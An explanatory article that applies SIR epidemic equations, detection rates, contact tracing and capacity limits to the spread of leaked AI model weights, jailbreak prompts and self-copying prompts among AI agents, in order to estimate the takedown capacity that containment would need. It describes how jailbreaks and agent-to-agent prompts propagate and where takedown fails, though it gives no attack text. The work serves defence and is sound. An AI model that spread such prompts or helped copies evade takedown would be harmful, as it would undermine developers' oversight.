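# Epidemic models of leaked AI model weights and jailbreaks, and the tracing capacity that takedown would need

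## What is an epidemic model, and what would be spreading?

An epidemic model is a set of equations for how something spreads from member to member of a population. The common kind sorts the population into groups, typically those who can catch a disease, those who are spreading it and those who no longer are, and gives the rates at which members move between them. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) set out the version on which most later ones build. Epidemiologists have used it for diseases from measles to Covid-19, and computer scientists have used it for worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers across a network.

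Leaked model weights, the files that make up an AI model, spread against the developer's wishes. So do jailbreaks, the prompts that people use to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. If these spread the way infections do, a developer could use the equations used for epidemics to estimate how fast someone would have to find and remove copies for the outbreak to shrink.

### Weights, leaks, jailbreaks and the two ways of stopping them

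A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in the model's network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers publish the file on purpose, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer a hosted model, keeping the file on their own servers and letting users send in text and receive answers.

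A leak happens when weights that a developer meant to keep private, or share only with chosen people, reach others without permission. The file may then appear on a hosting site or in a torrent, where downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. A copy that strangers can download from such a place is a public copy. A person or organisation with a private copy is a holder, and could upload the file again at any time.

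A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer requests that its training or a filter around it would otherwise block. It can be a few lines of text, or just an idea that one user describes to another. A related item is the self-copying prompt, which is text or an image that makes an AI agent pass the same text or image on. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools and often exchanges messages with other agents.

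Takedown is the removal of a public copy by its host, after a legal notice or under the host's own rules. It removes only the copy at that address, and anyone who has already downloaded it keeps their copy. A patch is a change a provider makes to its hosted model to stop a given jailbreak from working for any user. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a provider can roll out a fix to everybody, whereas an update to open weights works only where downstream developers adopt it. They also call open release one-directional: a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and can no longer observe or trace its use. They are writing about deliberate releases, but the point presumably applies to leaked weights too, since the files are of the same kind.

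### The SIR equations

The SIR model has three groups: susceptible, infectious and removed. Write S, I and R for the fraction of the population in each, so that S + I + R = 1. In the modern notation of Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, the equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of contacts per day in which one infectious member would pass on the infection if the other member were susceptible. Only a fraction S of those contacts are with susceptible members, so each infectious member causes βS new cases a day and all of them together cause βSI. These new cases move from the susceptible group to the infectious group. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious members stop being infectious, and the average infectious period is 1/γ. Nobody leaves the removed group, which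 includes both the recovered and the dead because in the model neither can catch or spread the infection.

Multiplying contacts per day by days infectious gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes. R0 is unrelated to the removed fraction R. Early on, when S is close to 1, the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, so cases grow exponentially at the rate β − γ and double every ln 2/(β − γ) days. If R0 is below one, the growth rate is negative and the infection dies out.

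As the outbreak spreads, the susceptible fraction S falls, and each case causes R0 × S new cases instead of R0. This number falls to one when S reaches 1/R0. So if a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune from the start, an outbreak cannot grow. This fraction is the immunity threshold, better known as the herd immunity threshold.

The total number of eventual cases follows from dividing the first equation by the third, which gives dS/dR = −R0 × S and therefore S = exp(−R0 × R) for an outbreak that starts from very few cases. At the end nobody is infectious, so S = 1 − R. Writing τ for the fraction of the population that ever catches the infection, the final-size equation is

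1 − τ = exp(−R0 × τ)

Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026), in *Bounds on R_0 and final epidemic size*, note that τ = 0 always solves the equation τ = 1 − exp(−R0 × τ), and that a positive solution exists only when R0 is above one. There is no simple formula for τ, but Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, gives a method that needs only a calculator. It starts with τ = 1 − 1/R0, calculates 1 − exp(−R0 × τ), and repeats the calculation with each result as the new τ until the value stops changing.

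### A worked example

With a transmission rate of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate of 0.2 per day, a case stays infectious for five days on average and R0 is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Early on, cases grow at a rate of 0.3 per day and double in about 2.3 days, so one case becomes about 20 after ten days and about 400 after twenty. The immunity threshold is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Faris's iteration for the share eventually infected gives 0.60, 0.78, 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 and settles at about 89%.

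The outbreak reaches 89% of the population, even though 60% immunity would have prevented it, because many people are still infectious at the peak. By then S has fallen to 40%, but 23% of the population is infectious, and those people go on infecting others, at less than one new case each, until the outbreak ends. About 11% never catch it. Kermack and McKendrick regarded this as one of their main findings. Two popular explanations for the end of an epidemic were that it had run out of victims or that the germ had weakened, but in their equations an epidemic can end without either.

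The table keeps recovery at 0.2 per day and varies only transmission.

| Transmission per day | R0 | Doubling time | Immunity threshold | Infectious at the peak | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 17 days | 17% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 6.9 days | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.3 days | 60% | 23% | 89% |
| 1.20 | 6 | 0.7 days | 83% | 53% | 99.7% |

When R0 is just above one, small changes in transmission have big effects. A rise in transmission from 0.24 to 0.30 nearly doubles the final size. This matters in practice because R0 is hard to measure. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, collected early estimates for Covid-19 that ran from 1.4 to 6.47, even though governments were counting cases. With those values, the final-size equation gives an epidemic that infects anywhere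 from about half the population to nearly all of it.

Chance also matters when there are few cases. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, recommend smooth equations like the ones above for large populations, and random versions for small populations and the first days of an outbreak. In the random version of the worked example, the next event for a lone case is either transmission (with probability 5/7) or removal (2/7). An outbreak that starts from a single case therefore dies out 40% of the time, even with an R0 of 2.5, so a leak that does not spread is weak evidence that leaks cannot spread.

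Two variants are common. An SEIR model adds a group E, for exposed, of members who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. An SIS model has no removed group, so a member who stops being infectious immediately becomes susceptible again.

Adding an exposed group with an average wait of two days lengthens the doubling time in the worked example from 2.3 days to 4.0, by Ma's formulas, but leaves R0 at 2.5. In the SIS model, the outbreak never ends and levels off with 60% of the population infectious at any one time.

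### What has to be true for the equations to hold

Bizzotto and colleagues define random mixing as the assumption that each infectious contact is with someone chosen uniformly at random from the whole community. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* separates this from the assumption that everyone catches the infection and passes it on equally easily. Neither assumption is strictly true of any human disease. For a file or a prompt, one would want to know whether a few people with large audiences do most of the sharing, and whether most of the population has any interest in receiving it.

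The rates β and γ have to stay constant, so a case three weeks old is exactly as likely to end tomorrow as one that began today. Kermack and McKendrick treated constant rates as a special case. In their general theory, both infectivity and removal vary with the time since infection, and the final-size equation still holds. A rate that varies with the calendar date is a bigger problem. If a news story sends thousands of people looking for a leaked model on the same afternoon, β that day will differ from its value a week earlier, and no single R0 applies to both days.

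The model requires spread to happen only by contact. Faris describes the population as a closed system with no reintroduction from outside, so every new case comes from an existing one, and the term βSI covers only these infections. In broadcast spread, by contrast, many people take something from one source. A post that ten thousand people read produces ten thousand cases with no chain between them, though the early curve can still look steep.

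The epidemic model also assumes that a removed case stays removed. This is nearly true for measles. For a public copy of the weights, it means that nobody uploads the file again after the host deletes it. For a jailbreak, it means that a patch also stops reworded versions.

### Who or what is the individual?

The table below gives one plausible interpretation of each group for leaked weights and jailbreaks. It does not show whether the rates behave as the equations require.

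| What spreads | Individual | Susceptible | Infectious | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | A host, meaning a computer on the network | A computer with the flaw that the worm exploits | A computer that runs the worm and sends out copies | A computer that someone has cleaned and repaired, or switched off |
| Leaked weights | A person or organisation | Someone who would want the file and lacks it | Someone who offers a public copy | Someone who no longer offers it, though perhaps still a holder |
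| Jailbreak prompt | A user or an account | A user who has not met the jailbreak and would try it | A user who shares it | A user who has stopped sharing it, or whose provider has patched it |
| Self-copying prompt | An agent, or one session of an agent | An agent that can receive the prompt and has not | An agent that holds the prompt and sends it on | An agent whose operator has reset or isolated it |

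Several cells in the table could have been filled in differently, since the modeller chooses what counts as an individual. Kermack and McKendrick faced this choice when they compared their curve with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. The deaths were human, but the equations modelled rats, because they reasoned that plague in people reflects plague in rats. They listed the assumptions this required, including that every rat was equally susceptible and that fleas were so plentiful that rats might as well infect one another directly. They admitted that none of the assumptions strictly held and warned against reading anything into the fitted constants. The curve still followed the deaths fairly well. Download counts for a leaked model could mislead in a similar way, since a rising curve may fit the equations even if no downloader passed the file to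 anyone.

Veterinary epidemiologists often count units larger than a single animal, such as local outbreaks. *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* estimates R0 for a cattle disease in Sardinia from 68 local outbreaks, so its figure of 1.73 is the average number of new outbreaks each outbreak causes. The estimate assumes two weeks between an outbreak and the ones it causes. With one and a half weeks, the same data give 1.55, and with four weeks they give 2.50. Estimating R0 for leaks would require a similar interval, between an upload and the uploads it leads to.

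With AI agents, there are more ways to define the individual. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, define it as an agent in one active session. The same AI model can then be susceptible in one conversation and infectious in another, and a session becomes susceptible again when its operator resets it, so the R group is not permanent. The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) count whole agents instead. For jailbreaks, a model could count either accounts or people. If a provider bans an account for sharing a jailbreak, the removal is permanent in a model of accounts, but a model of people has to allow for the user opening a new account, which is closer to SIS.

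Some epidemic models track two populations that infect each other. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), these are datasets and AI models. Kermack and McKendrick had earlier modelled diseases with an intermediate host, such as malaria, in the same way. They found that neither population has a threshold of its own, and that an epidemic depends on the product of the two population densities.

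Leaked weights fit that pattern fairly well, with public copies and downloaders as the two populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public copy stays up for ten days and gets 100 downloads a day, and that one downloader in 500 later puts up a public copy. Each copy then leads to 1,000 downloads and two new copies, so the outbreak grows. If takedown cuts the life of a copy to four days, each one leads to 400 downloads and 0.8 new copies, so the number of public copies falls. The outbreak is then contained as measured by public copies, but before it ends, the first copy will have led to a chain of five on average, including itself. Those five will have given the weights to about 2,000 people, nearly all of whom never upload anything but still have the file.

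## How do detection, isolation and tracing change an outbreak?

The SIR equations describe an outbreak that nobody tries to stop. To model a response, suppose that someone detects infectious members at a rate of δ per day and isolates each one at once, so that they infect nobody else. Isolated members form a fourth group, Q, and the equations become:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI − δI

dQ/dt = δI − γQ

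dR/dt = γI + γQ

Infectious members now leave their group by recovery or by detection, at a total rate of γ + δ, so a case spreads infection for 1/(γ + δ) days on average. Multiplying by β gives the controlled reproduction number:

Rc = β/(γ + δ)

The outbreak shrinks when Rc is below one, which requires the detection rate δ to exceed β − γ, the growth rate of the uncontrolled outbreak. In the earlier worked example, with transmission at 0.5 per day and recovery at 0.2 per day, detection must exceed 0.3 per day.

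| Detection per day | Average days infectious | Cases detected | Rc | Early course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0% | 2.5 | doubles every 2.3 days |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 33% | 1.67 | doubles every 3.5 days |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 | doubles every 6.9 days |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 60% | 1.0 | stays level |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 67% | 0.83 | halves every 6.9 days |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.5 | halves every 1.4 days |

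At the threshold, responders detect 60% of cases before those cases end on their own. This equals the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, because detection and immunity each have to remove the same share of transmission. The equations also keep δ constant regardless of the number of cases, which assumes unlimited staff.

Isolation is rarely perfect. In a model of testing and tracing by Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2022), isolated people still infect others, but at a reduced rate. If isolated cases in the worked example still spread the infection at a tenth of the usual rate, a detection rate of 0.4 would give 1.0 new cases per case instead of 0.83. Repeated uploads of leaked weights would weaken takedown in a similar way. If a quarter of the people whose public copies were removed by a host uploaded the file again, a detection rate of 0.4 would have the same effect as a rate of 0.3 without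 re-uploads.

Even with Rc below one, cases do not fall to zero if new ones keep arriving from outside. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2020) included a steady inflow of infected travellers, and its controlled outbreaks levelled off instead of ending. Holders of leaked weights could provide a similar inflow. At an Rc of 0.8, each upload starts a chain of five copies, as in the earlier takedown example, so a holder who uploads one copy a day adds five new public copies a day for as long as the uploads continue.

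### How much spreading happens before detection?

A constant detection rate, like a constant recovery rate, takes no account of how old a case is. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, instead let infectiousness and the chance of having symptoms vary with the time since infection. They defined θ as the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or that comes from people who never develop any. If health workers isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each case still causes R0 × θ new ones. Isolation alone therefore controls the outbreak only if

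θ < 1/R0

With an R0 of 2.5, θ has to be below 40%. The equations with constant detection are a special case in which θ becomes the share of transmission that occurs before detection, which is γ/(γ + δ). This share falls to 40% when δ reaches 0.3.

If isolation prevents only a fraction ε of the transmission that comes after symptoms, the reproduction number is R0 × (1 − ε + εθ). For an R0 of 2.5, the limit on θ falls from 40% to 33% if isolation is 90% effective, and to 20% if it is 75% effective. At 60% or less, isolation fails even if nobody spreads the infection before showing symptoms.

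Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four viruses from published studies. The last column of the table is 1/R0.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Limit on θ for perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | 25% to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0% to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | 5% at the highest R0 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | 20% at the highest R0 |

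They concluded that effective isolation was enough to control SARS, but that smallpox would also need contact tracing. Influenza would be very hard to control even with both, and isolation and tracing would have done little against the early spread of HIV. Although HIV spreads less readily than smallpox, almost all of its transmission happens before symptoms are visible.

For a leaked file, θ would be the share of copying that happens before anyone who could act notices the copy. Any delay between noticing and removal adds to θ, as it does in the disease model. The hypothetical public copy described earlier, with 100 downloads a day for ten days, has an R0 of 2, so the host has to remove it before half of the downloads have happened, within five days. If the same 1,000 downloads instead started with 500 on the first day and halved each day after that, R0 would still be 2, but the host would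 have only one day.

Copies shared in private groups, where nobody who would act sees them, resemble infections without symptoms, so all copying from them counts towards θ. If half of the new copies in this example are made from them, no takedown is fast enough to control the spread. For a jailbreak, the condition applies to deleting posts or banning accounts one by one, but not to patching.

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, still regard R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb, but they warn that θ can mislead when measured during a response. If people with symptoms start isolating sooner, a larger share of the remaining transmission comes from people without symptoms, so the measured θ rises because the response is working. Similarly, if hosts are already removing copies quickly, most of the remaining copying will happen before detection,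 and the leak will look harder to control than it is.

### Tracing forwards and backwards

Isolation deals with detected cases, and contact tracing uses them to look for undetected ones. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* places tracing between acting only on observed cases, which takes few resources but often fails, and acting on the whole population, which usually works but takes many. Undetected cases are most likely to be among the contacts of detected ones, so tracers can concentrate on those contacts.

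Forward tracing finds the people whom a known case infected, and backward tracing finds the person who infected the known case. If A infected both B and C, and B tests positive, backward tracing from B leads to A, and forward tracing from A then leads to C. For leaked weights, forward tracing would start from a public copy and find who downloaded it, and backward tracing would start from a re-upload and find the copy it came from.

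Finding those links may be harder with files than with diseases. Mutations in a pathogen's genes can help epidemiologists work out who infected whom, as Müller and Kretzschmar (2021) note in *Contact tracing*. Exact copies of a file have no mutations, so tracers would need the host's download records or a file that the developer had marked differently for each recipient. In a torrent, one downloader may receive pieces from dozens of others rather than from a single source. Jailbreaks might be easier to trace if users reword them as they pass them on.

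If isolation has brought an outbreak down to 1.5 new cases per case (Rc = 1.5), tracing has to prevent more than a third of those new cases for the outbreak to shrink, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. In general, tracing has to prevent a share greater than 1 − 1/Rc. The share it prevents depends on how many new cases the tracers reach and how early they reach them. If they reach 80% of new cases, each after half of its spreading is over, they prevent 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of transmission, which is enough. If 60% of the spreading is over by then, they prevent only 32%, and the outbreak continues to grow. Tracers who reach only half of the new cases have to reach them before a third of the spreading is over.

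This arithmetic takes both quantities as given, but deriving them from the course of the outbreak is harder because tracing makes cases depend on one another. Müller, Kretzschmar and Dietz (2000), in *Contact tracing in stochastic and deterministic epidemic models*, pointed out that this dependence exists even at the start of an epidemic. Whether one person is still infectious tomorrow can depend on whether a test finds their contact today, so adding a constant tracing rate to the SIR equations is not enough. The three authors still derived the threshold for growth and the probability of a major outbreak. The same dependence affected the formula of Fraser and colleagues, which treated isolation and tracing as independent events. When isolation was imperfect, the formula overestimated the effect of tracing, sometimes substantially, compared with a simulation of individual cases.

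### What delay and missed contacts do

Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, extended that work to tracing that takes time. Let p be the probability that tracers reach a given contact, d the share of cases detected without tracing, and T a fixed delay between detecting a case and reaching its contacts. When p is small, the reproduction number with tracing is approximately

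Rc − ½ × p × d × exp(−(γ + δ)T) × (Rc² + Rc)

The Rc² term is the effect of backward tracing and the Rc term is the effect of forward tracing, so backward tracing contributes more whenever Rc is above one. Both effects shrink exponentially with the ratio of the delay to the average infectious period.

In the worked example, a detection rate of 0.133 per day gives an Rc of 1.5. Responders detect 40% of cases without tracing, and a case stays infectious for three days on average. If tracers reach 30% of contacts instantly, the formula puts Rc at about 1.28, with backward tracing contributing 0.135 of the reduction and forward tracing 0.09. If they take three days, Rc falls only to 1.42, and nearly two-thirds of the benefit is lost. Rc stays above 1 in both cases, so the outbreak would still grow. The approximation matched simulations well only when up to about 30% of contacts were traced, so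 it cannot show how much tracing would bring Rc below 1.

Forward tracing works better when there is a latent period, a wait between catching an infection and passing it on. Müller and Koopmann found that a latent period as long as the tracing delay cancels the delay's effect, and that with a longer one, forward tracing works better than it would with no latent period and no delay. For leaked weights, the latent period is the time between downloading the file and uploading it again. If downloaders typically wait a month, tracers who can identify them have a month to act. If downloaders start sharing as they download, as torrent users do, tracers have no time to act before the file spreads further.

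Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated tracing without restricting p to small values. Each outbreak began with 5, 20 or 40 cases. For every case, the program drew a number of potential new infections and a time for each. A potential infection happened only if the case was not yet in isolation at that time. Tracers found each new case with a fixed probability, and traced cases went into isolation as soon as they had symptoms. Missed cases isolated after a delay that averaged 3.8 days in the short version and 9.1 days in the long one. An outbreak counted as controlled if it caused no new infections between weeks 12 and 16 and had stayed below 5,000 cases. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

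The baseline had an R0 of 2.5, 20 initial cases, the short delay and 15% of transmission occurring before symptoms. Controlling 90% of these outbreaks required tracing 80% of contacts. Tracing 80% controlled 31% of outbreaks with the long delay, compared with 89% with the short one. It controlled 37% if one case in ten never had symptoms, because those cases never isolated and tracers missed the people those cases infected. The share of contacts that had to be traced to control most outbreaks rose from under 50% at an R0 of 1.5 to over 70% at 2.5 and over 90% at 3.5.

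Under Fraser and colleagues' condition, the baseline outbreak should be controllable without tracing if cases are isolated at their first symptom, because each case would then cause only 2.5 × 15% = 0.375 new cases. In the simulation, only traced cases were isolated that promptly, and the others kept infecting people for days. Tracing therefore helped mainly by removing the delay before isolation. A host that removed public copies within minutes of when they became noticeable might gain little from this kind of tracing, though tracing could still find copies that nobody would otherwise notice.

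The 15% figure for transmission before symptoms was an early guess, and a later simulation, *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, used a central value of 48%. At that level, even perfect isolation at the first symptom fails to contain an outbreak once R0 exceeds about 2.1, so tracers have to reach people before they fall ill. In simulations by Contreras and colleagues, traced contacts isolated without waiting for symptoms. With 1.8 new cases per undetected case, tracing 66% of contacts without delay stabilised the outbreak, while tracing 33% only slowed it.

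Actual outbreaks provide much weaker evidence for tracing than these simulations do. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, covered 18 modelling studies and 14 observational ones. The modelling studies consistently found that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the spread, in one case by cutting the reproduction number from 2.2 to 0.57. The observational studies also associated tracing with better control, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. They cautiously concluded that health workers have two to three days after a person's first symptoms to isolate them and quarantine at least 80% of their contacts. Those figures are specific to Covid-19, and a leak would need its own, based on how soon copies lead to further copies.

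### Superspreading

An average of 2.5 new cases per case is compatible with very different outbreaks. Each case might infect two or three people, or most might infect nobody while a few infect dozens. Epidemiologists call the second pattern superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, k, following work by Lloyd-Smith and colleagues in 2005. Müller and Hösel (2020), in *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model*, define it through the variance of the number of new cases that each case causes:

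variance = R0 × (1 + R0/k)

A smaller k means more uneven spread. If everyone is equally infectious for the same length of time, k is infinite. The SIR equations use constant rates, which give a k of 1 because some cases happen to last longer than others. Hellewell and colleagues used 0.16, an estimate from SARS. k can also describe how unevenly AI agents pass on a prompt.

The table shows the consequences for an R0 of 2.5 with no intervention. It assumes that the number of new cases each case causes follows a negative binomial distribution, as such models usually do.

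| k | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that an outbreak from one case dies out | Other cases with the same source as a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8% | 11% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 29% | 40% | 5 |
| 0.16 | 64% | 79% | 18 |

The 40% for a k of 1 comes from the earlier worked example. With a k of 0.16, three separate leaks would all die out about half the time.

Uneven spread favours backward tracing, as the last column shows. Tracers can reach someone who infected 20 people from any of those 20 cases, but can reach someone who infected one person from only one case. Tracing backward from a random case therefore tends to lead to the bigger spreaders, and through them to many other people they infected. On average, it leads to R0 × (1 + 1/k) others, which rises from 5 to 18 as k falls from 1 to 0.16. Forward tracing from a random case leads to an average of 2.5 people whatever k is.

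However, tracing can find more cases without preventing more. If one person infects twenty others at a party, those twenty may already be infecting people by the time tracers identify the party and find the guests. Müller and Hösel modelled superspreading and found that it makes tracing more effective when few cases have symptoms, when tracers find most contacts, or when people become infectious well after they develop symptoms. In other conditions it can make tracing less effective. With values suited to Covid-19, it made only a modest difference.

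Researchers also disagree about how much better backward tracing is than forward tracing. Kojaku and colleagues reported that it was far more effective, but *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* showed that this does not hold in general. Kojaku and colleagues' simulations ran each epidemic to completion before applying isolation and tracing, which overstated how much tracing could achieve.

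With leaked weights, the superspreader would be a public copy that gets most of the downloads. Backward tracing from several re-uploads would tend to lead to that copy, if the links could be established at all, and removing it would prevent further downloads from it. But if most of the downloads came on the first afternoon, after a news story, removing the copy would prevent few of them. It would then be more useful to trace forward from that copy to the people who already have the file, before they upload it again.

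## What happens when tracing capacity runs out?

With a constant detection rate of 0.4 per day, responders deal with four cases a day when there are ten and 40,000 a day when there are 100,000, which no real team can do. Once everyone on the team is busy, new cases have to wait and cause more cases in the meantime.

### The tipping point

Let I stand for the number of active public copies of a leaked file, instead of a fraction of the population, and let r be the rate at which that number grows when nobody responds. In the SIR equations, r was β − γ. Early in a leak, when most people who would want the file still lack it, constant detection gives dI/dt = rI − δI. Now suppose that the team can remove at most C copies a day. It removes either δI or C copies a day, whichever is smaller, and once it reaches its limit the equation becomes

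dI/dt = rI − C

Growth and removal balance when rI = C, so the tipping point is

I* = C/r

The team removes copies faster than new ones appear only below the tipping point. Above it, removals fall further behind new copies every day because rI keeps growing while C stays the same.

If the number of copies doubles daily, the growth rate r is ln 2, or about 0.693 per day. A team that can remove 200 copies a day can then keep up with at most 200/0.693, or about 289, active copies. Both the growth rate and the removal rate are illustrative, not estimates from a real leak.

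Starting from I₀ copies, the number at time t is I* + (I₀ − I*) × exp(rt), so with daily doubling, the distance from the tipping point I* also doubles each day. Suppose the team takes half a day on average to remove a copy when it has time to spare (δ = 2). It keeps up with fewer than 100 copies. Between 100 copies and the tipping point of 289, it works at its limit, but the total still falls. From 280 copies, the total drops to 100 in about four and a half days and is close to zero four days later. From 300 copies, it reaches about 12,000 after ten days. If nobody responded, 280 copies would become 300 in less than two and a half hours.

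A controlled reproduction number below one therefore no longer guarantees containment. With δ = 2 it is below one for both starting points, yet one of the two outbreaks escapes. The same thing happens in models of diseases with limited treatment. *Formation of spatial patterns in epidemic model with constant removal rate* represents treatment capacity by the same constant term as the equation above. In *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021), treatment increases with the number of cases up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is relatively low, the disease can persist under conditions in which a small outbreak would die out, which mathematicians call a backward bifurcation.

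A sharp ceiling probably overstates how much the team can remove, since people usually slow down before they reach their limit. In the model by Heidecke and colleagues, testing and tracing lose efficiency gradually as the workload grows. *Stability and bifurcation analysis of a SIR model with saturated incidence rate* (2015) uses a formula for treatment that levels off similarly. If takedown follows that formula, daily removals are δI/(1 + δI/C) and the tipping point is C/r − C/δ. For the same team, this lowers the tipping point from 289 copies to 189.

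### What a delay costs

If one copy spreads unnoticed for D days, there are exp(rD) copies by the time anyone responds. To stop the growth, the team then needs a capacity of at least

C = r × exp(rD)

If copies double every day, there are 128 after a seven-day delay, and the team has to remove about 89 a day. If they double every 12 hours, there are 16,384 after the same delay, and the team has to remove about 22,700 a day. The table gives the minimum daily removals for other illustrative cases.

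| Doubling time | Unnoticed for 3 days | Unnoticed for 7 days | Unnoticed for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 89 | 22,700 | 1.45 million |
| 1 day | 5.5 | 89 | 710 |
| 2 days | 1 | 4 | 11 |

The largest of these figures is unrealistic, because a leak would run out of people who want the file before reaching it. But the table shows that a developer can conclude little about the necessary capacity without knowing the growth rate. For a seven-day delay, doubling the growth rate raises the required capacity from 89 removals a day to 22,700, and halving it lowers the requirement to 4.

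A small shortfall in capacity grows quickly. A team that can remove 80 copies a day instead of 89 faces about 1,700 copies a week later, and by then it needs a capacity of nearly 1,200 a day. Spare capacity reduces the total work. With 10% more than the minimum, a team that stays fully occupied until the end takes three and a half days to clear the 128 copies and removes about 340 in total, including new ones that appear along the way. With twice the minimum, it finishes in one day and removes about 180.

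Because copies grow exponentially, ten times the capacity allows only ln 10/r more days of delay, or 3.3 doubling times. Overton and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of Covid-19 tracing. Each outbreak began with one case in a population of households, with an R0 of 3. Health workers diagnosed 70% of infections and traced two-thirds of contacts, after an average delay of two days. They then observed those contacts for 14 days. Capacity was the number of people they could observe at once, either 800 or 8,000. Outbreaks that reached the lower limit took 13.9 days on average, and those that reached the higher one took 22.5 days. The difference of 8.6 days corresponds to a doubling time of about 2.6 days.

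The extra capacity only slightly raised the chance of stopping an outbreak. Of the 6,507 simulated outbreaks, 81.2% reached the limit of 800 and 76.8% still reached the limit of 8,000. Overton and colleagues reported that the larger capacity raised the odds of extinction without overload by about 10% in relative terms. In their simulations, 20.4% of outbreaks died out without reaching 8,000, compared with at most 18.8% that died out without reaching 800. Many of the outbreaks that died out probably did so by chance while there were only a few cases, which even the smaller team could easily handle. In most of the others, tracing two-thirds of contacts after a delay did not bring the reproduction number below one. Such an outbreak eventually exceeds any team's capacity, so a larger team only delays the overload.

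### Control that lasts only while tracing keeps up

If tracing brings the reproduction number below one, capacity determines how large a shock the responders can absorb. Contreras and colleagues studied this in a model of Germany, with a population of 80 million. Each undetected case caused 1.8 new cases, just under the 1.89 that testing and tracing could control. Tracers could find at most 300 infected contacts a day, a limit they reached when the country was detecting 718 cases a day. The other 418 were found by testing people with symptoms or were infections among people already in isolation.

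The researchers then added 4,000 undetected cases, nearly all within a week, to represent people returning from summer holidays. With the limit at 718 detected cases a day, cases rose, stayed under the limit and slowly fell back, but with the limit at 470, they passed it and the outbreak accelerated. Contreras and colleagues call the controlled state metastable, meaning it is stable until a large enough disturbance ends it. Smaller disturbances can also end it if they recur. The system with the higher limit could absorb 3,331 extra cases once. When the same influx came every six weeks, the second overwhelmed it, and when it came every three months, the third did.

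Overload can also come without any shock. When the researchers raised the number of new cases per undetected case from 1.8 to 2.0, cases grew slowly for about 100 days until they reached the tracing limit, then rose steeply, although nobody's behaviour had changed since the first day. A developer watching a leak could see weeks of slow growth and conclude that takedown was almost working.

Arrivals from outside take up tracing capacity even when they are too few to count as a shock. If holders upload Φ new copies a day, the tipping point falls to (C − Φ)/r, so 50 uploads a day would lower the earlier figure of 289 copies to 216. Malmberg and Britton (2020), in *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective*, found that when tracing capacity is limited, travel restrictions can help more than earlier epidemic studies had often concluded. In their simulations,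 moderate restrictions greatly reduced the probability of an epidemic if tracing worked well but was close to being overwhelmed.

Pausing tracing is also risky. In *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak with an R0 of 1.5 that diagnosis and tracing together kept shrinking. Tracing regained control after a 30-day pause. After a 50-day pause, there were more cases than the tracers could handle, and the outbreak kept growing after tracing resumed.

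### A sudden jump in outbreak size

*Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues, 2021) simulated about ten million people on a grid to find out how a limit on testing affects the final size of an outbreak. Each outbreak started with 100 cases, and each day an infectious person could infect four fixed neighbours and one randomly chosen stranger. Half of those infected developed symptoms clear enough for health workers to isolate and test them at once. After a positive test, the four neighbours went into quarantine and joined the queue for testing. Health workers could test 1,000 people a day, or one in 10,000, which was the highest rate in any European country during the first months of Covid-19.

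Without testing, the share of people eventually infected rose gradually once R0 passed 1, as it does in the SIR model. With testing, almost nobody caught the disease when R0 was below about 2.5, but about half the population caught it when R0 was just above that value.

Testing and quarantine held the reproduction number just below one when R0 was 2.3, but slightly above one when R0 was 2.7. At the higher R0, cases grew slowly until more people needed a test each day than could get one. Some infected people then got their tests late and had longer to infect others, so the reproduction number climbed back towards 2.7. The growth rate rose with it, so cases grew faster than exponentially.

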